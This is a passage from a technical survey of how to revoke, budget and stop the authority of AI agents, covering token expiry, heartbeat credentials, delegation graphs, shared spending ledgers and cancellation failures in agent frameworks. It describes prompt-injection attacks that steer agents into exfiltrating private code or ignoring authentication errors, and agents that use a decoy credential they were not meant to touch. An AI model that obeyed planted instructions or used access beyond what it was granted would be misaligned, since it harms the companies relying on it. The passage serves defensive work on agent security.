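| Renewable access, no absolute timeout | 100 calls | 432,100 calls |

In the first two rows, expiry ends the thief's access long before anyone notices the theft, so revocation contributes nothing. For a new five-minute token, revocation is faster only if detection takes less than 280 seconds. In the last row, only revocation stops the thief, but faster signalling would barely help. Cutting the propagation delay from 20 seconds to zero prevents 100 calls, whereas detecting the theft an hour earlier prevents 18,000. A steered agent also belongs in the last row, because its runtime keeps renewing its token.

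The detection delay includes the time people take to decide. Railway revoked the stolen build credential three and a half hours after an alert reached an engineer. At the invoice agent's rate, that delay would allow another 63,000 calls after the alarm. An automatic policy like the one in step 2 removes this part of the delay, but it also acts on alarms that a person would have dismissed.

### Offline checks and lookups

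Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, say that revoking a token is extremely hard or even impossible if a service checks it entirely offline. They consider the extra delay of an online lookup acceptable in most cases because networks are so widely available.

Looking up the invoice agent's token on every call takes 18,000 queries an hour. If the accounting system reused each answer for 30 seconds, it would make only 120 queries an hour, but it might accept up to 150 calls after a revocation. Alternatively, it could verify the agent's reading calls offline and look up the token only before each payment proposal. If one call in 50 proposes a payment, that takes 360 queries an hour. After a revocation, a thief could still read invoices until the token expired but could not propose a payment.

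A company that uses lookups must also decide what happens when the authorization server doesn't respond. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, claims that introspection lets calls through in this case, but whoever runs the service can choose to have the accounting system refuse them instead. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, describe a protocol that blocks an action until the system has current information about the agent's authority, which means an outage can stop every agent.

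Shared signals are a compromise between the two. The accounting system verifies the token offline and checks the session against a local list, which it updates as events arrive. This avoids a network exchange for each call, but the list is only as current as the last event received.

### Chains of agents

Revocation becomes harder when agents pass work to one another. Suppose the invoice agent asks a second agent to check a vendor, and the second agent asks a third, run by a credit-rating company, whether the vendor is solvent. If the clerk withdraws the invoice agent's access, the other two should lose whatever access they had through it.

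The OpenID Foundation's paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) calls revocation in such arrangements "largely unsolved". The difficulty depends on how the agents delegate. With OAuth token exchange, the invoice agent asks the authorization server for a narrower token for the second agent. The server issued every token in the chain, so it can cancel them, but each delegation requires a network exchange. Formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits instead let an agent add restrictions to its own token and pass the result on without contacting the issuer. The issuer may then have no record of the third agent's token, and South sees no clear, immediate way to pass a revocation down to it.

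Zhu and Wang describe a descendant agent that was offline during the revocation and returns with a stored authorization record that was valid before its ancestor lost authority. Their protocol checks at every protected action whether any ancestor's authority has ended. Subramanian and Sengupta similarly have the service follow the chain of grants back to the user, so that revoking the first grant works as an emergency stop for all the agents below. Both designs require the service to have up-to-date information at the moment of the call, which brings back the overhead of a lookup.

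South expects shared signals and OpenID Provider Commands to carry revocations between systems. OpenID Provider Commands is a protocol that lets an identity provider directly order a service to end an account's session. South also recommends limiting how many operations a credential allows, since nobody can guarantee that a revocation reaches every system in time. Standards work on chains has only begun. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), an individual's draft submitted to the IETF, includes "real-time cascading revocation" in its scope.

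### Heartbeat-bound credentials

Deochake, of the security company SentinelOne, proposes a way to end the whole chain's access without delivering a revocation message. In Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials (HBHC), a child agent can authenticate only with recent proof that its parent is still running.

1. Every ten seconds, the parent signs a statement containing the number of the current time interval. This is the heartbeat.
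2. To make a call, the child takes the latest heartbeat and signs it together with a random challenge from the service.
3. The service checks on its own clock that the heartbeat is no more than 30 seconds old. It then verifies the parent's signature, the link between parent and child, and the child's signature, all without contacting another system.
4. When an operator shuts down the parent, the heartbeats stop. The last one soon becomes too old, and services refuse the child's calls.

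If W is the time for which a child can still authenticate after the shutdown, then

W ≤ maximum heartbeat age + heartbeat interval + clock error.

With the default settings, this is 30 + 10 = 40 seconds plus the clock error. In 40 seconds, an agent making 5 calls a second could still make 200 calls.

The bound depends on several assumptions. Clocks must agree closely, and each service must have stored the parent's public key before any network failure. The parent must keep its heartbeat key in secure hardware, because a thief who extracted it could produce heartbeats until services received a network message to stop trusting the key. Somebody must also notice the problem and shut down the parent, because a parent steered by prompt injection may send heartbeats as regularly as before. Deochake therefore gives the full exposure as the detection time plus W, which is the A + P of the extended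 bound.

The measured window was 39.2 seconds with the default settings. In a test with three levels of agents, the lowest agent lost access after 8.16 seconds, slightly over that test's 8-second bound. Deochake also ran five agents on GPT-4o-mini and killed their orchestrator, the agent that assigned them work. With ordinary OAuth tokens, the agents made 175 more calls during the 44.7 seconds of the test. With HBHC, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none afterwards. Both groups made about four calls a second, but the OAuth tokens still had almost an hour left. At that pace, the agents using them would have made some 14,000 calls before the tokens expired.

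In another test, an attacker used prompt injection to tell an agent to ignore authentication errors and carry on. A defence that only filtered the model's inputs and outputs let the agent make 20 calls after revocation. With HBHC, the agent kept trying, but the services refused all ten attempts.

The paper's headline result, a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, depends on comparing HBHC's 40 seconds with the lifetime of a one-hour token that nobody revokes. Compared with a five-minute token, the improvement is 7.5-fold. A service that looked up every token over a working network would refuse the calls sooner than HBHC. The argument for heartbeats is stronger when services can't reach the authorization server, or when agents are at the end of a chain that the server doesn't know about.

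### Withdrawing a single delegation

HBHC treats the agents as a tree in which each agent has one parent, but companies may want to share agents. Suppose the vendor-checking agent also works for a contracts agent. If the company revokes everything below the invoice agent, vendor checks for contracts stop too, although nobody withdrew that permission. If it revokes only the agents in its own systems, the credit-rating company's agent may keep its access.

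*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) defines exactly which agents should lose authority. Let H be a graph in which each arrow, or edge, stands for one delegation, and let reach(H) be the set of agents that somebody can get to by following arrows from a trusted starting point. If the company withdraws the delegation e, the agents that should lose authority are

reach(H) \ reach(H without e).

An agent loses its authority if the withdrawal leaves it with no path. The vendor-checking agent keeps its authority because it still has a path through the contracts agent. Without that path, it would lose its authority, and so would the credit-rating agent behind it.

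A company that withdraws several delegations at once has to calculate their effects together. The vendor checker stays authorised if either the invoice agent's delegation or the contracts agent's is withdrawn, but it has no path left if both are. Two separate calculations on the original graph would wrongly leave it authorised. In random graphs with shared agents, Liu and colleagues found that combining separate calculations missed at least one agent in about 21% of the batches they tried. This error would matter most during an incident, when a company may withdraw many delegations at once.

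In VERA, the organisation behind each delegation signs it, so a service that holds the signed evidence can work out who has lost authority without asking a central server. Verifying the evidence for 2,000 agents took under half a second, and a service does this when a revocation arrives, not on each call. The method assumes that services already have the organisations' public keys and that no organisation signs contradictory records. It also assumes that one surviving delegation path is enough to keep an agent's authority, so a company that requires approval from both the invoice agent and the contracts agent would need a different formula.

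To test the method, Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another valid path, VERA always preserved the agent's authority, while revoking the whole subtree always removed it. This difference follows from the definitions, so it mainly confirms that the software works. It is more informative that agents were shared in 13 of the 25 combinations, though the researchers designed these workflows themselves rather than taking them from real companies.

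VERA leaves delivery of the revocation to another system. Liu and colleagues suggest planning for v × (TTL + propagation delay) operations in the meantime, where v is the call rate and TTL means "time to live". The formula suits a service that relies on stored revocation information for a set time, like the accounting system that reuses its lookups for 30 seconds.

### Lost signals and missing subscribers

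A service that never receives the revocation event will keep accepting the token, so P has no limit in the extended bound and the thief keeps access until the token expires. Short token lifetimes therefore limit the harm when revocation fails. The Shared Signals Framework lets the two sides check that their connection works, but a check once a minute could still leave a failure undiscovered for a minute, during which the invoice agent could make 300 calls.

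Heartbeat systems deal with this by refusing access when messages go missing, so network trouble can stop valid work. In Deochake's simulation, losing 10% of heartbeats led services to refuse 0.15% of legitimate attempts. The paper reasons that an agent must miss four heartbeats in a row before it is refused, which would predict a rate of only 0.01%. Sending heartbeats in advance or over two routes brought the simulated rate down to 0.01%. But if no heartbeats get through for about 40 seconds, all the child agents lose access, however well they have behaved.

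Other services don't subscribe to signals, so someone has to revoke access in each one by hand, as some Drift customers did with their API keys. CAEP may also spread slowly because products from different companies must interpret its events the same way. The OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026) shows that a profile for this purpose was still under review a year after CAEP became final.

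*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes putting the subscription on the agent's side. A separate component holds the agent's private keys in secure hardware and listens for shared signals. If the identity provider revokes the agent's access, the component destroys the keys. The agent's tokens are bound to those keys through DPoP, so any service that requires a fresh proof of possession will reject them, even if that service has never subscribed to the signals. A service that accepts plain bearer tokens would still let the agent in.

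### False alarms

Automatic revocation also stops agents that have done nothing wrong. If the monitoring system wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of the invoice agent's 432,000 daily calls, it would halt the agent about four times a day. After a halt at night, the invoices might wait until the clerk came back and approved the agent again. An attacker who knew what triggered the alarm could set it off to disrupt the company's payments.

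An unambiguous trigger should reduce such errors. *Optional Traps* (2026) reports tests with a decoy credential that no agent needed for its task. Any agent that used it lost access immediately. In one test, three attacking agents used the decoy 39 to 59 seconds after the system offered it. The system refused their 58 later requests while other agents kept access. This is good evidence that revocation can single out one agent, but weaker evidence that it prevents theft, because all 90 attempts to export data went to a nonexistent address and would have failed anyway.

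Even this trigger caught a legitimate agent. In another test, an agent that had the correct key in its instructions found the decoy, chose to use it instead and lost its access. A company could reduce the disruption from such mistakes by first restricting the agent's role, for instance by blocking payment proposals but still letting it read invoices, and ending the session only after a person has reviewed the alert. A steered agent could then send no more payment proposals to the finance department, but it could still read the company's prices until the review.

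## The case for limiting operations and tasks instead of time

With either an expiry time or a revocation signal, the number of calls a thief can make with a stolen credential depends on speed. A thief who makes 36 calls a second can make about seven times as many before a five-minute token expires as one who keeps to the invoice agent's rate of 5 a second. The same ratio applies to calls made while a revocation signal is on its way. Some researchers therefore want credentials to expire after a fixed number of operations or a single task. A credential limited to 50 calls allows only 50 at any speed, and it expires without a revocation signal.

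### Tokens as cached permissions

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) gives operation limits a formal model borrowed from processor design. Each processor core keeps copies of the memory it uses in its own small cache. When one core changes a value, the copies in the other caches go out of date, and keeping them consistent is called cache coherence. Parakhin, an engineer at Okta, treats an access token as one of these copies. The token records a permission that existed when the authorization server issued it, so it goes out of date when that permission is revoked.

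For each capability (something an agent may do to a resource), the model puts the agent in one of four states. The agent can hold the capability with the right to delegate it, be its only holder, share it with other agents, or have lost it. Only one agent at a time may have the right to delegate. Parakhin matches these states, transition by transition, to those of MESI, a standard hardware protocol. The match is partial because permissions can expire or run out, which has no equivalent in MESI. The damage occurs between states, when the server has ordered a revocation but services still accept the agent's calls.

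The number of calls that get through depends on the revocation strategy. Let r be the agent's calls per unit of time, P the delay before a revocation takes effect, Q the interval between checks, L the token lifetime and n the operation budget. The last column gives Parakhin's simulation results for an agent making 100 calls per tick, the simulator's unit of time.

| Strategy | What ends the access | Most calls after revocation | Simulated calls |
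|---|---|---|---|
| Eager invalidation | The server notifies every holder at once | r × P | 100 × 5 = 500 |
| Check on use | The next periodic check with the server | r × (P + Q) | 100 × (1 + 23) = 2,400 |
| Time lease | The token expires | r × L | 100 × 60 = 6,000 |
| Operation budget | The budget runs out | n | 50 |

The proof for the last row is short:

1. The server issues a credential with a budget of n operations, and each call uses up one.
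2. The agent has made k calls when the server revokes the capability.
3. The agent can still make the remaining n − k calls.
4. The budget is now zero. The agent has to ask the server for a new credential, and the server refuses.

So the agent makes at most n − k calls after the revocation, which is never more than n. This limit doesn't depend on the rate r, because a faster agent only reaches step 4 sooner. A rate limit, by contrast, slows a revoked agent but never forces it back to the server for a fresh decision.

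The bound applies to each capability separately. If the invoice agent held a separate 50-call credential for each of reading invoices, reading purchase orders and proposing payments, it could make 150 calls after a revocation.

### Parameters behind the simulated totals

The simulated agent copies sales records into a customer database. The server revokes the agent's credential at tick 0, just after issuing it, so every strategy faces its worst case. Parakhin ran each strategy ten times with different random seeds and got the same total every time, because this scenario has no randomness. If the simulator lets the agent make 100 calls a tick for 60 ticks, it will count 6,000 calls. The totals therefore confirm that the simulator follows the formulas, but they are not evidence about real agents.

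These figures also depend heavily on the parameters. The 120-fold advantage of the budget over the lease is 6,000 divided by 50, and a lease of half a tick would have matched the budget. The figure for checks on use assumes a network delay of one tick, while the figure for eager invalidation assumes five. If both assumed five ticks, checks on use would allow 2,800 calls.

Parakhin's two other scenarios involve randomness. In a simulated bank, ten slower agents act in about half of all ticks, and the server revokes access down a chain of delegations. Eager invalidation let through 14.9 unauthorised operations on average, the lease 29.9, the budget 32.3 and checks on use 35.3. The budget did no better than the lease, partly because the revocation came only 20 ticks before the lease was due to expire, and partly because slow agents take a long time to use up a budget. The longest time a revoked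 credential stayed usable averaged 37 ticks with the budget and 20 with the lease.

In the remaining scenario, monitoring detects a burst of unusual activity and triggers the revocation. The budget allowed 16 unauthorised operations and the lease allowed 2,951, but Parakhin had set the lease to last 3,000 ticks in a 300-tick simulation, so it could not expire. Parakhin concludes that agents performing more than about ten operations a second should not hold time-limited credentials, but none of the scenarios tests that threshold.

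### Counting the invoice agent's calls

With a budget of 50 calls, the invoice agent would return to the authorization server every ten seconds, or 8,640 times a day. That would add 2% to its calls, compared with less than 0.1% for five-minute tokens. A thief with a new five-minute token could make 1,500 calls at the agent's own rate, or 10,800 at 36 calls a second. A budget of 1,500 would limit the thief to 1,500 calls at any rate.

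These figures hold only if the thief can't control the counter. In Parakhin's simulation, the agent keeps its own count and asks for renewal when the count reaches zero. A thief with a copied token would ignore that count, so the enforcement point has to keep it instead. If three services each verify the token offline and count separately, a budget of 50 operations allows up to 150. To share one count, the services have to contact a central counter or each other, which brings back the overhead of a lookup on every call.

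A budget also needs an expiry time. Someone who finds a credential with 50 unused calls in last year's log file can still make 50 calls. If the credential also has a lifetime L and was t old when the thief copied it, the thief can make at most

N = min(n, r × (L − t))

calls without renewing it.

A steered agent's runtime does renew. It uses up one budget after another, and the server grants each request until somebody notices the problem. With a detection delay A, such an agent can make up to

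N = r × A + n

calls. If the company takes a day to notice that the invoice agent is proposing false payments, this comes to 432,050 calls. A revocation signal that takes 20 seconds to arrive would allow 432,100. The budget saves 50 calls out of more than 400,000, and its real value in this case is that it still works if the signal never arrives.

### Access that ends with the task

OpenAI's task token gives an agent temporary authority that expires when its task ends. Time limits and operation limits can't do this because they don't track whether the agent has finished. The token identifies the runtime and the requester, and it can also state a permitted purpose. The company can check each request against that purpose before exchanging the token for a narrower credential.

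For the invoice agent, one exchange could work like this:

1. The clerk asks the agent to process the 40 invoices that arrived on Tuesday. The authorization server verifies the runtime and issues a task token that names the clerk, the runtime and the purpose: match these 40 invoices and propose their payment.
2. The agent matches invoice 17 to its purchase order. The runtime sends the task token to the authorization server and asks for a credential to propose the payment.
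3. The server checks that the task is still open, that the request comes from the named runtime, and that invoice 17 is one of the 40. It issues a credential for a single proposal, valid for five minutes, with the amount from the purchase order and the supplier's bank account from the company's vendor records.
4. The accounting system compares the proposal with the credential, accepts it and marks the credential as used.
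5. After the last invoice, the runtime reports that the task is finished. The server closes the task token and refuses any further exchange.

If a false footer on invoice 17 makes the agent propose payment to a different bank account, the accounting system rejects it at step 4. The attempt to renew the document-signing subscription fails at step 3 because none of the 40 invoices is for that subscription. After step 5, any unused credential remains valid for at most five minutes. But the runtime has to report the end of the task, and this may never happen if the agent crashes or is steered, so the task token also needs an absolute timeout.

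The scheme works only if every step from the user's request to the credential preserves the details of the task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a research survey, gives the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The policy records the summary and the recipient correctly, but the system then issues a credential that simply permits sending mail. The mail service can validate that credential correctly and still let the agent write to Bob. In the same way, a credential that specifies only "propose payments" would let the false bank account through at step 4.

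Companies can build parts of this scheme with existing tools. OpenFGA's *Task-Based Authorization*, a guide to an authorization engine, describes agents that start with no permissions and receive only those a task needs, such as creating a ticket in one named project. The credential delegation draft submitted to the IETF builds on OAuth token exchange and ties each delegated token to specific operations and resources. Agent protocols may not supply the other parts. Google's A2A has tasks, but AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that it leaves their authorization boundaries to each implementation. A credential that an agent obtains partway through an A2A task doesn't automatically cover later messages in the same task.

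Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents* that the token exchange standard can record who is acting for whom, but doesn't make the next authorisation depend on the agent's earlier actions. If the runtime twice requests a credential to propose payment of invoice 17, a server that keeps no other records will issue two. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* therefore has the system check every action against both the task and the state the task has built up so far. That state can only reduce what the agent may still do.

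### Operations of unequal weight

A limit on the number of operations counts reading an invoice the same as deleting a database. PocketOS lost its production database to a single command, which even a limit of one operation would have allowed. In the Drift theft, one of the intruder's queries could return 2,000 support cases, so a limit of 50 queries could still have exposed 100,000 cases. Parakhin accepts that the model limits how many unauthorised operations an agent performs, not how much harm they do, and that an attacker could use up the limit on the most damaging ones.

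*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a budget that an agent uses up while it holds extra authority. Each minute of read access might use 1 unit, write access 3 and administrative access 9. The rate rises when the agent nears a forbidden combination of privileges or repeatedly requests more access. Access beyond a small baseline ends after a set time or when the budget runs out, whichever comes first. The budget refills gradually.

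In their worked example, a coding agent has a budget of 600 units that refills at 5 units a minute. To repair a failing build, the agent reads the code for six minutes and then holds read and write access for another six, using 93 units in total. Requesting read and write access at the start and keeping both for 20 minutes would have used 240 units. The rates are illustrative, and the researchers leave open whether a model would choose the plan that uses fewer units.

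In the second part of the example, an attacker plants an instruction on a public issue page, and the agent starts collecting its user's private code. By the time the budget runs out, the agent has held eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each, long enough to copy them. A fixed rule separate from the budget stops it from publishing the code. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their bound "limits exposure rather than harm". They would forbid irreversible actions or require approval for each use. For the invoice agent, the finance department already gives this approval when it releases each payment.

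### Who renews the budget

If the authorization server renews the budget automatically, a steered agent gets a new one whenever it requests one. If the clerk has to renew it, a budget of 50 calls would interrupt her every ten seconds, and she would soon approve without looking. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Their own design refills the budget automatically and prompts the owner only when a request would exceed it. In the attack example, the design combines 22 requests for private repositories into one prompt, which is easier to recognise as suspicious than 22 separate ones.

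A company could instead set one call budget for the whole task. If matching an invoice usually takes ten calls, 40 invoices need about 400, and the agent would contact the clerk only when something unusual happened. But an agent chooses its own steps, and a missing purchase order might lead to dozens of extra searches. A budget of 400 would then stop legitimate work, while a budget of 4,000 would give an attacker 3,600 calls more than the task usually needs. An attacker could also use up the budget deliberately to block the agent's work, which would delay payments to suppliers. Parkinson and colleagues regard that as an attack on availability rather than a failure of safety.

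### Two agents and one permitted purchase

Limiting each agent separately doesn't enforce a limit they share. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that has permission to buy one item. It passes the job to two purchasing agents and allows each to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the company ends up with two items.

Passing the budget down the delegation chain doesn't fully solve this. In Muruaga's model, infrastructure outside the language model tracks the budget, and each agent inherits a record of what the agents above it have already used. Muruaga proves that an agent can never reach more than the one above it, but the proof covers only a single chain. Two agents side by side both inherit a record of zero purchases, so each can still buy one item unless they share a budget.

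Zhou and Zhang's reply is a shared record in which an agent must reserve an item before buying it:

1. Agent A asks to buy. The record shows one item left, so the system reserves it for A and reduces the remainder to zero.
2. Agent B asks to buy, and the system refuses.
3. If A's purchase succeeds, the system confirms the reservation. If A cancels, the item becomes available again.

The system has to check and reserve in one indivisible step. Otherwise, A and B could both read "one left" before either reserves it.

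*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) applies the same method to money. In a simulation, 50 purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often they ordered. The company would accept a total potential loss of $250,000 over the period. When a supplier's price jumped, many of the agents decided to buy at once. With only individual limits, the fleet exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, by an average factor of 2.4. With 1,000 agents and the same limit, the factor was 48.

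The simulation assumes that the agents share a trigger, but Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also find support for this assumption in records of agents running on public benchmarks. When agents working on different tasks encountered the same planted instruction, an average of 84% took the same external action. Limits on individual agents offer little protection if one false supplier notice can reach every agent in a company.

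With a shared ledger, the simulated fleet stayed within the limit in every run. The ledger charges each order for the loss that would probably remain after refunds and cancellations, so a signed contract uses more of the budget than a draft order. When an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into small orders, individual limits let all of it through, while the ledger admitted $459,000.

This protection also blocks some useful work. The ledger allowed only 14% of the orders in the buying rush, and once the budget was gone, ordinary purchases had to wait for the next period. The protection also depends on correct prices. When the simulated ledger charged half of what it should have, the fleet exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. That figure rose to 59% when the price jump also reduced the share of each order that the company could recover from 75% to 25%. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler consider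 correct pricing the main unsolved problem.

Keeping the ledger takes little time on one machine, where a reservation and its confirmation took 2.6 microseconds in a test without permanent storage. Agents spread over many machines have to coordinate before they spend, and if they can't reach the ledger, the company must either stop purchases or risk overspending. The company could limit this problem by requiring reservations for payments and letting agents read data without them.

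Retries remain difficult even with a shared record. If the connection times out after agent A sends its order, the supplier may already have received it, and a second attempt would buy a second item. Conventional software attaches the same identifier to both attempts so that the supplier can recognise the repeat. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may instead respond to the timeout by making a new plan, such as splitting the order or using a different tool, and the new request no longer matches the old one. The item therefore has to stay reserved in the record until somebody has asked the supplier what happened. Revoking A's permission in the meantime blocks another attempt but doesn't cancel an order the supplier has already accepted.

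## Whether ending a session stops the work

Services refuse an agent's next call once its session expires, is revoked or uses up its call budget. A company that ends a session usually also wants to stop the agent's payments, deletions and messages, but some of these can still go ahead because the agent started them while its access was valid.

OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its authority as separate operations. If the security team kills an invoice agent's process, the access token stays valid, and anyone who has stolen a copy can keep using it. If the team revokes the token instead, the process keeps running, and so does any work it has already handed to another system. The team has to do both, and even after it kills the process and revokes every token it knows of, work can continue elsewhere.

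| What remains | How it can still take effect |
|---|---|
| Queued job | At 10:01 the agent put a batch of payment proposals in a queue. Another program submits them at 10:05 with its own credentials. |
| Scheduled task | The agent had set up a nightly export of vendor records, and the scheduler runs it at 02:00. |
| Derived credential | The agent had exchanged its token for a narrower one and given it to the vendor-checking agent. |
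| Reservation | The agent had reserved money for a purchase. Confirming the purchase takes only the reservation number. |
| Accepted call | The accounting system accepted a call one second before the revocation and is still processing it. |

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, by Zhu and Wang, includes all five in a longer list. The agent protocols MCP and A2A don't solve the problem either. Both let a client cancel a task, but a server can acknowledge the request while the work continues.

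### Six agent frameworks after a cancellation

Companies often cancel a single run or give it a deadline instead of killing the whole process. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026), an independent researcher, tested whether this works in six open-source frameworks for building an agent's runtime. Khan wrote small programs that each exercise one control, such as cancellation. The programs use scripted tool calls instead of a language model, so a model's randomness doesn't affect the results. Where a tool would send an email or a payment, it adds a line to a log instead. Khan decided in advance what would count as a failure, which for cancellation was a line logged after the framework had reported the cancellation to its caller.

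| Framework and version | Cancelled while a tool was running | Deadline passed while a tool was running |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Late effect | Late effect |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Late effect | No late effect |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Late effect | Late effect |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Late effect | No late effect; rejects timeouts on blocking tools |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Late effect | Effect first, timeout error afterwards |
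| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Late effect | Late effect |

LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no timeout setting for a whole run in these versions, so Khan set the deadline in the surrounding program.

In the five Python frameworks, the late effects after cancellation came from tools on worker threads. Python agents usually run on an event loop, which switches between tasks whenever one of them pauses to wait for something. The loop can cancel such a task by raising an error inside it at its next pause. But many tools use ordinary blocking code, such as a database driver that does nothing else until the reply arrives. The framework runs these tools on a separate thread so that they don't hold up the loop, and the loop cannot interrupt that thread. A cancellation then goes like this:

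1. The runtime starts the payment tool on a worker thread and waits for the result.
2. An operator cancels the run.
3. The runtime stops waiting and reports that the run has ended.
4. The thread finishes preparing the payment and sends it.

Three of the Python frameworks also ran a version of the tool written as a task on the event loop, and cancellation stopped that version. On Node, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, even this version ran to completion, because Node cannot interrupt a promise (an object that represents a pending result). Whether cancellation works therefore depends on how the tool was written, and an operator cannot tell that from a "cancelled" status.

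Revoking the token as well would help if the revocation reached the accounting system before the thread sent its payment. With the 20-second propagation delay assumed earlier, a payment sent five seconds after the revocation would still be accepted.

Khan also tested Temporal, a system for running long jobs that survive crashes, since a company might switch to it to avoid these problems. A blocking tool still took effect after cancellation unless it sent Temporal regular heartbeats, the only documented way for a running tool to receive a cancellation. A tool that overran its deadline also took effect. Temporal's documentation describes both behaviours, so developers can plan for them.

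These tests show that late effects can happen, but not how often they do in real deployments. Khan also searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and counted thirteen reports of related failures, two of them about cancellation. In one of those two, a LlamaIndex handler ran to completion after its run had timed out or a user had cancelled it. The reports don't give a failure rate either, because nobody knows how many runs went as intended. Each late effect in the tests was a single action already under way, whereas a stolen token allows thousands of calls. Even so, one action can do serious damage, as in the PocketOS deletion.

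The same study found that while a run was paused at an approval gate for a person's decision, an action running in parallel could still take effect.

### A gate in front of every effect

Khan proposes SoundGate, a separate program that has to release each side effect before a tool performs it. A short wrapper around the tool, 22 lines in Python, sends the gate the run's identifier and a name for the action, such as "propose payment of invoice 17". With the gate in place, the cancelled payment goes differently:

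1. The operator cancels the run, and the gate adds it to a list of cancelled runs.
2. The worker thread, which is still running, reaches the payment and asks the gate for release.
3. The gate finds the run on its list and refuses.
4. The wrapper reports that the tool did not perform the action, and no payment goes out.

The gate also refuses any action it has already released, so a retry under the same name can't propose the payment again. When Khan repeated the failed cancellation and timeout tests with the gate in place, no late effect got through in any of the six frameworks.

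An exchange with the gate on the same machine took a median of 53 microseconds. Saving each decision to disk before answering, so that the gate could survive a crash, raised the median to between 7 and 11 milliseconds. In twenty simulated customer-service conversations, the gate without disk storage added about a millisecond to each change the agent made and refused no legitimate changes. If one in 50 of the invoice agent's calls proposes a payment, a delay of 11 milliseconds per proposal adds only about four seconds an hour.

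The protection depends on complete mediation, meaning that every side effect passes through the gate. If a developer forgets to wrap a tool, its side effects bypass the gate. Khan also describes a stricter setup in which the operating system blocks the tool's process from reaching any network address except the gate's. An unwrapped tool then fails with an error on first use, which alerts the developer. Effects that don't use the network, such as writing to a shared file, need separate restrictions.

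The gate is also a new point of failure. If it goes down, the wrappers block every action, which protects the company but halts the agent's payments. The gate also can't recall an action it released just before the cancellation, such as a payment request already on its way to a bank.

### One worker with two sources of authority

A company's gate cannot control work that another company's systems have already accepted. Zhu and Wang illustrate this with a remote worker that acts for two sources of authority, A and B. In the running example, A could be the clerk's approval of the invoice agent and B a manager's approval of the contracts agent, where both agents send jobs to the same purchasing worker.

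Under A, the invoice agent puts a message in the worker's queue and reserves an item with a supplier. The company then withdraws A. It cancels the task and receives a success response, revokes the token, and confirms that the agent's process has exited. Even though each of these steps succeeded, the worker can still read the message and turn the reservation into an order.

Shutting down the worker would prevent the order but would also stop the worker's jobs for the contracts agent. VERA would let the worker keep its authority through B, but it doesn't deal with the message already in the queue.

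Zhu and Wang call the state the company wants root-scoped quiescence, where a root is an original source of authority. It holds when no new effect in any listed system can depend on the withdrawn root. Work under B may continue, and effects that have already happened stay as they are. To reach this state:

1. A central ledger records a cut. In a single step it retires the current version of A and freezes a list of the systems, channels and messages in transit that depend on it. Nobody can now issue or extend authority under the old version, but work already authorised under it can still take effect.
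2. Each system that can carry out an effect installs a fence, a permanent entry in its own log. After the fence, it rejects every attempt that relies on the old version of A. It issues a receipt for each effect that it accepted before the fence and that was still unsettled at the cut or arrived later.
3. The systems close the remaining jobs. A job that B alone could authorise may continue if a fresh decision moves it to B without changing what it does. A job that needs both A and B can't move to B.
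4. The systems account for every message between them. Each message sent must match a record that the other side accepted it, rejected it or let it expire. Without this check, two systems could both report empty queues while a message was travelling between them.
5. A verifier combines the reports and gives a verdict.

Each system needs its own fence because the ledger can't stop them all at the same instant. A supplier may accept an order after the cut but before its own fence takes effect. That order stands, but the supplier has to report it to the company.

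The verdict is "quiescent" if every listed system has its fence and the verifier can account for every job, effect and message. It is "not quiescent" if evidence shows that something is still live, such as an open job. Missing or contradictory evidence makes it "indeterminate". Waiting doesn't change either of these verdicts to "quiescent" without new evidence. If a service offers no way to inspect or block its work, the verdict stays "indeterminate", because an idle service can look the same as one that is about to place an order.

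Zhu and Wang built a local version and ran 17 test cases. In the cases that compare cancellation, cut and fence, a worker process scheduled an effect and the controller then intervened. The worker acknowledged the cancellation but then attempted the effect anyway.

| Cases | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cancellation only | Late effect accepted |
| 1 | Cut without a fence | Late effect accepted; not quiescent |
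| 2 | Cut and fence | Late effect rejected; quiescent |
| 2 | Restart, or a process with outdated data, after the fence | Late effect rejected; quiescent |
| 1 | Job moved to an independent authority | Job continued; quiescent |
| 1 | Two effects accepted before the fence | Both had receipts; quiescent |
| 2 | Open job or message in transit | Not quiescent |
| 2 | Opaque service or missing fence | Indeterminate |
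| 4 | Conflicting or invalid records and requests | Handled as specified |

All 17 cases matched the expected outcomes. The first three rows are the most useful because they show that the fence stopped the late effect and that neither the cancellation nor the cut alone did.

The test effects were only records in a local file, and the researchers wrote both the cases and the expected outcomes. No real MCP server, payment service or supplier took part. A separate checker confirmed all 17 results and rejected 44 altered records, which is good evidence that the software follows its design. But the quiescent verdict also depends on real suppliers installing fences and reporting every open job, which the researchers did not test.

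### Receipts and enforcement

A company also needs evidence that each system is actually enforcing a revocation. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* divides the process into six stages:

- C0: the issuer records the revocation.
- C1: the transmitter queues a signed event.
- C2: the receiver acknowledges the event.
- C3: the receiver verifies and stores it.
- C4: every gateway in front of the tools starts refusing the old authority.
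- C5: no call with that authority takes effect during a stated period.

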